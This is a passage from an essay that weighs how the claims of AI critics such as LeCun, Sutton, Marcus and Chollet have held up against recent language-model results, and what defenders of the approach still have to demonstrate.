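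Despite the date he gives, Erdil does not think AI research is on the wrong path altogether. For 2027 he predicts systems that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions are useful because anyone will be able to check them. If they fail, that would support the critics who say today's systems adapt badly to new or physical tasks.

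### How the critics' claims have fared

| Critic | Claim that has failed | Claim that survives | What has shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Language models cannot learn simple physical facts from text or cope with long chains of steps | Text alone will not give AI human competence in the physical world | He now stresses the physical world and grants that models excel at programming and mathematics |
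| Sutton | Text is a poor starting point for learning by trial, at least where answers can be checked | Deployed models do not learn continually from experience | Developers now use much more of his own field, reinforcement learning |
| Marcus | More training would not overcome the models' weakness in mathematics | Their abilities may not be robust in open-ended work | His question is now how robust the models' symbolic reasoning is |
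| Chollet | Systems built on language models cannot adapt to unfamiliar tasks | They have not matched people across all the skills people can learn | He expects AGI sooner |

LeCun's clearest mistake was predicting, in a 2022 podcast, that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because no text explains this. Language models could answer such questions within about a year. He had underestimated how much models could learn about the physical world from text. His claim about acting in that world has held up better, because describing what happens to a cup is much easier than controlling a hand to pick it up. But, as with self-driving cars, difficulty with physical tasks is weak evidence about intellectual work.

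Mathematics is weaker evidence against Sutton's position, partly because he had excluded it in advance. In the 2025 interview he said that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to discover how the world works. This was a fair distinction to draw before the 2026 results. ARC-AGI-3 is harder for him to set aside, because the system has to discover the rules of each game by acting. However, Astra keeps what it discovers in its notes or its reasoning, and there is no evidence that playing one game makes it better at the next. A system that remembered and built on years of such experience would be much closer to what Sutton wants.

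In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the system vindicates his campaign of nearly a decade for symbolic world models, because Astra turned the games into explicit logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. He is right that the system benefits from symbols. But he had also argued that developers would have to depart from pure neural networks to get them, and here a trained network seems to write the symbols itself. OpenAI has not explained in detail how Astra works, so it is too early to say how much help the network had.

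He also points to a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. In September 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them. One task is to translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check, with little or no human help. A month later, Axiom's agents did this for the classification of finite simple groups. The company's staff directed the agents, so the judges might not accept the result, but it comes very close to meeting the terms. Other tasks, such as writing a book that deserves a Pulitzer Prize, will better test his remaining doubts.

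Chollet, by contrast, said what would count as progress, built a test for it and revised his forecast when systems did well. He also replaced each test once systems had mastered it. This fits his stated aim of finding what people can do and AI cannot, since a test that systems have mastered no longer reveals a difference. Replacing the tests would be evasive if he still claimed that systems had made no progress.

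### What defenders still have to show

The strongest evidence for language models comes from tasks where a system can check whether it has succeeded, such as proving theorems, writing programs that must pass tests, and playing games. To support the claim that the approach is sufficient for AGI, defenders need comparable results in work that has no quick and reliable check, such as choosing a research question, editing a film or managing a project for a year. Epoch's study is a start, and repeating it on new tasks in several professions would be much more informative than another mathematics prize.

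Defenders of large language models also have to show that a model can learn a job. A new employee makes mistakes, remembers the corrections and is usually much better after six months. A fair test would give a model the same training and six months, then compare its work with the employee's. The model may be able to pass with a longer memory and better notes, or it may need to keep changing its weights while it works. Defenders who expect notes to be enough should say so before the test, because otherwise they could count either result as a success.

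Those who agree with Patel need to show only that language models can find a method that will do everything, even if the models can't do everything themselves. That requires evidence that AI can produce new ideas about learning as well as carry out experiments that people choose. Faster work at Anthropic is encouraging evidence, but most of it concerns tasks that somebody has already defined. If AI did discover a new method that led to AGI, LeCun or Sutton might still have been right about what language models lacked but wrong to tell people that working on them would lead nowhere.
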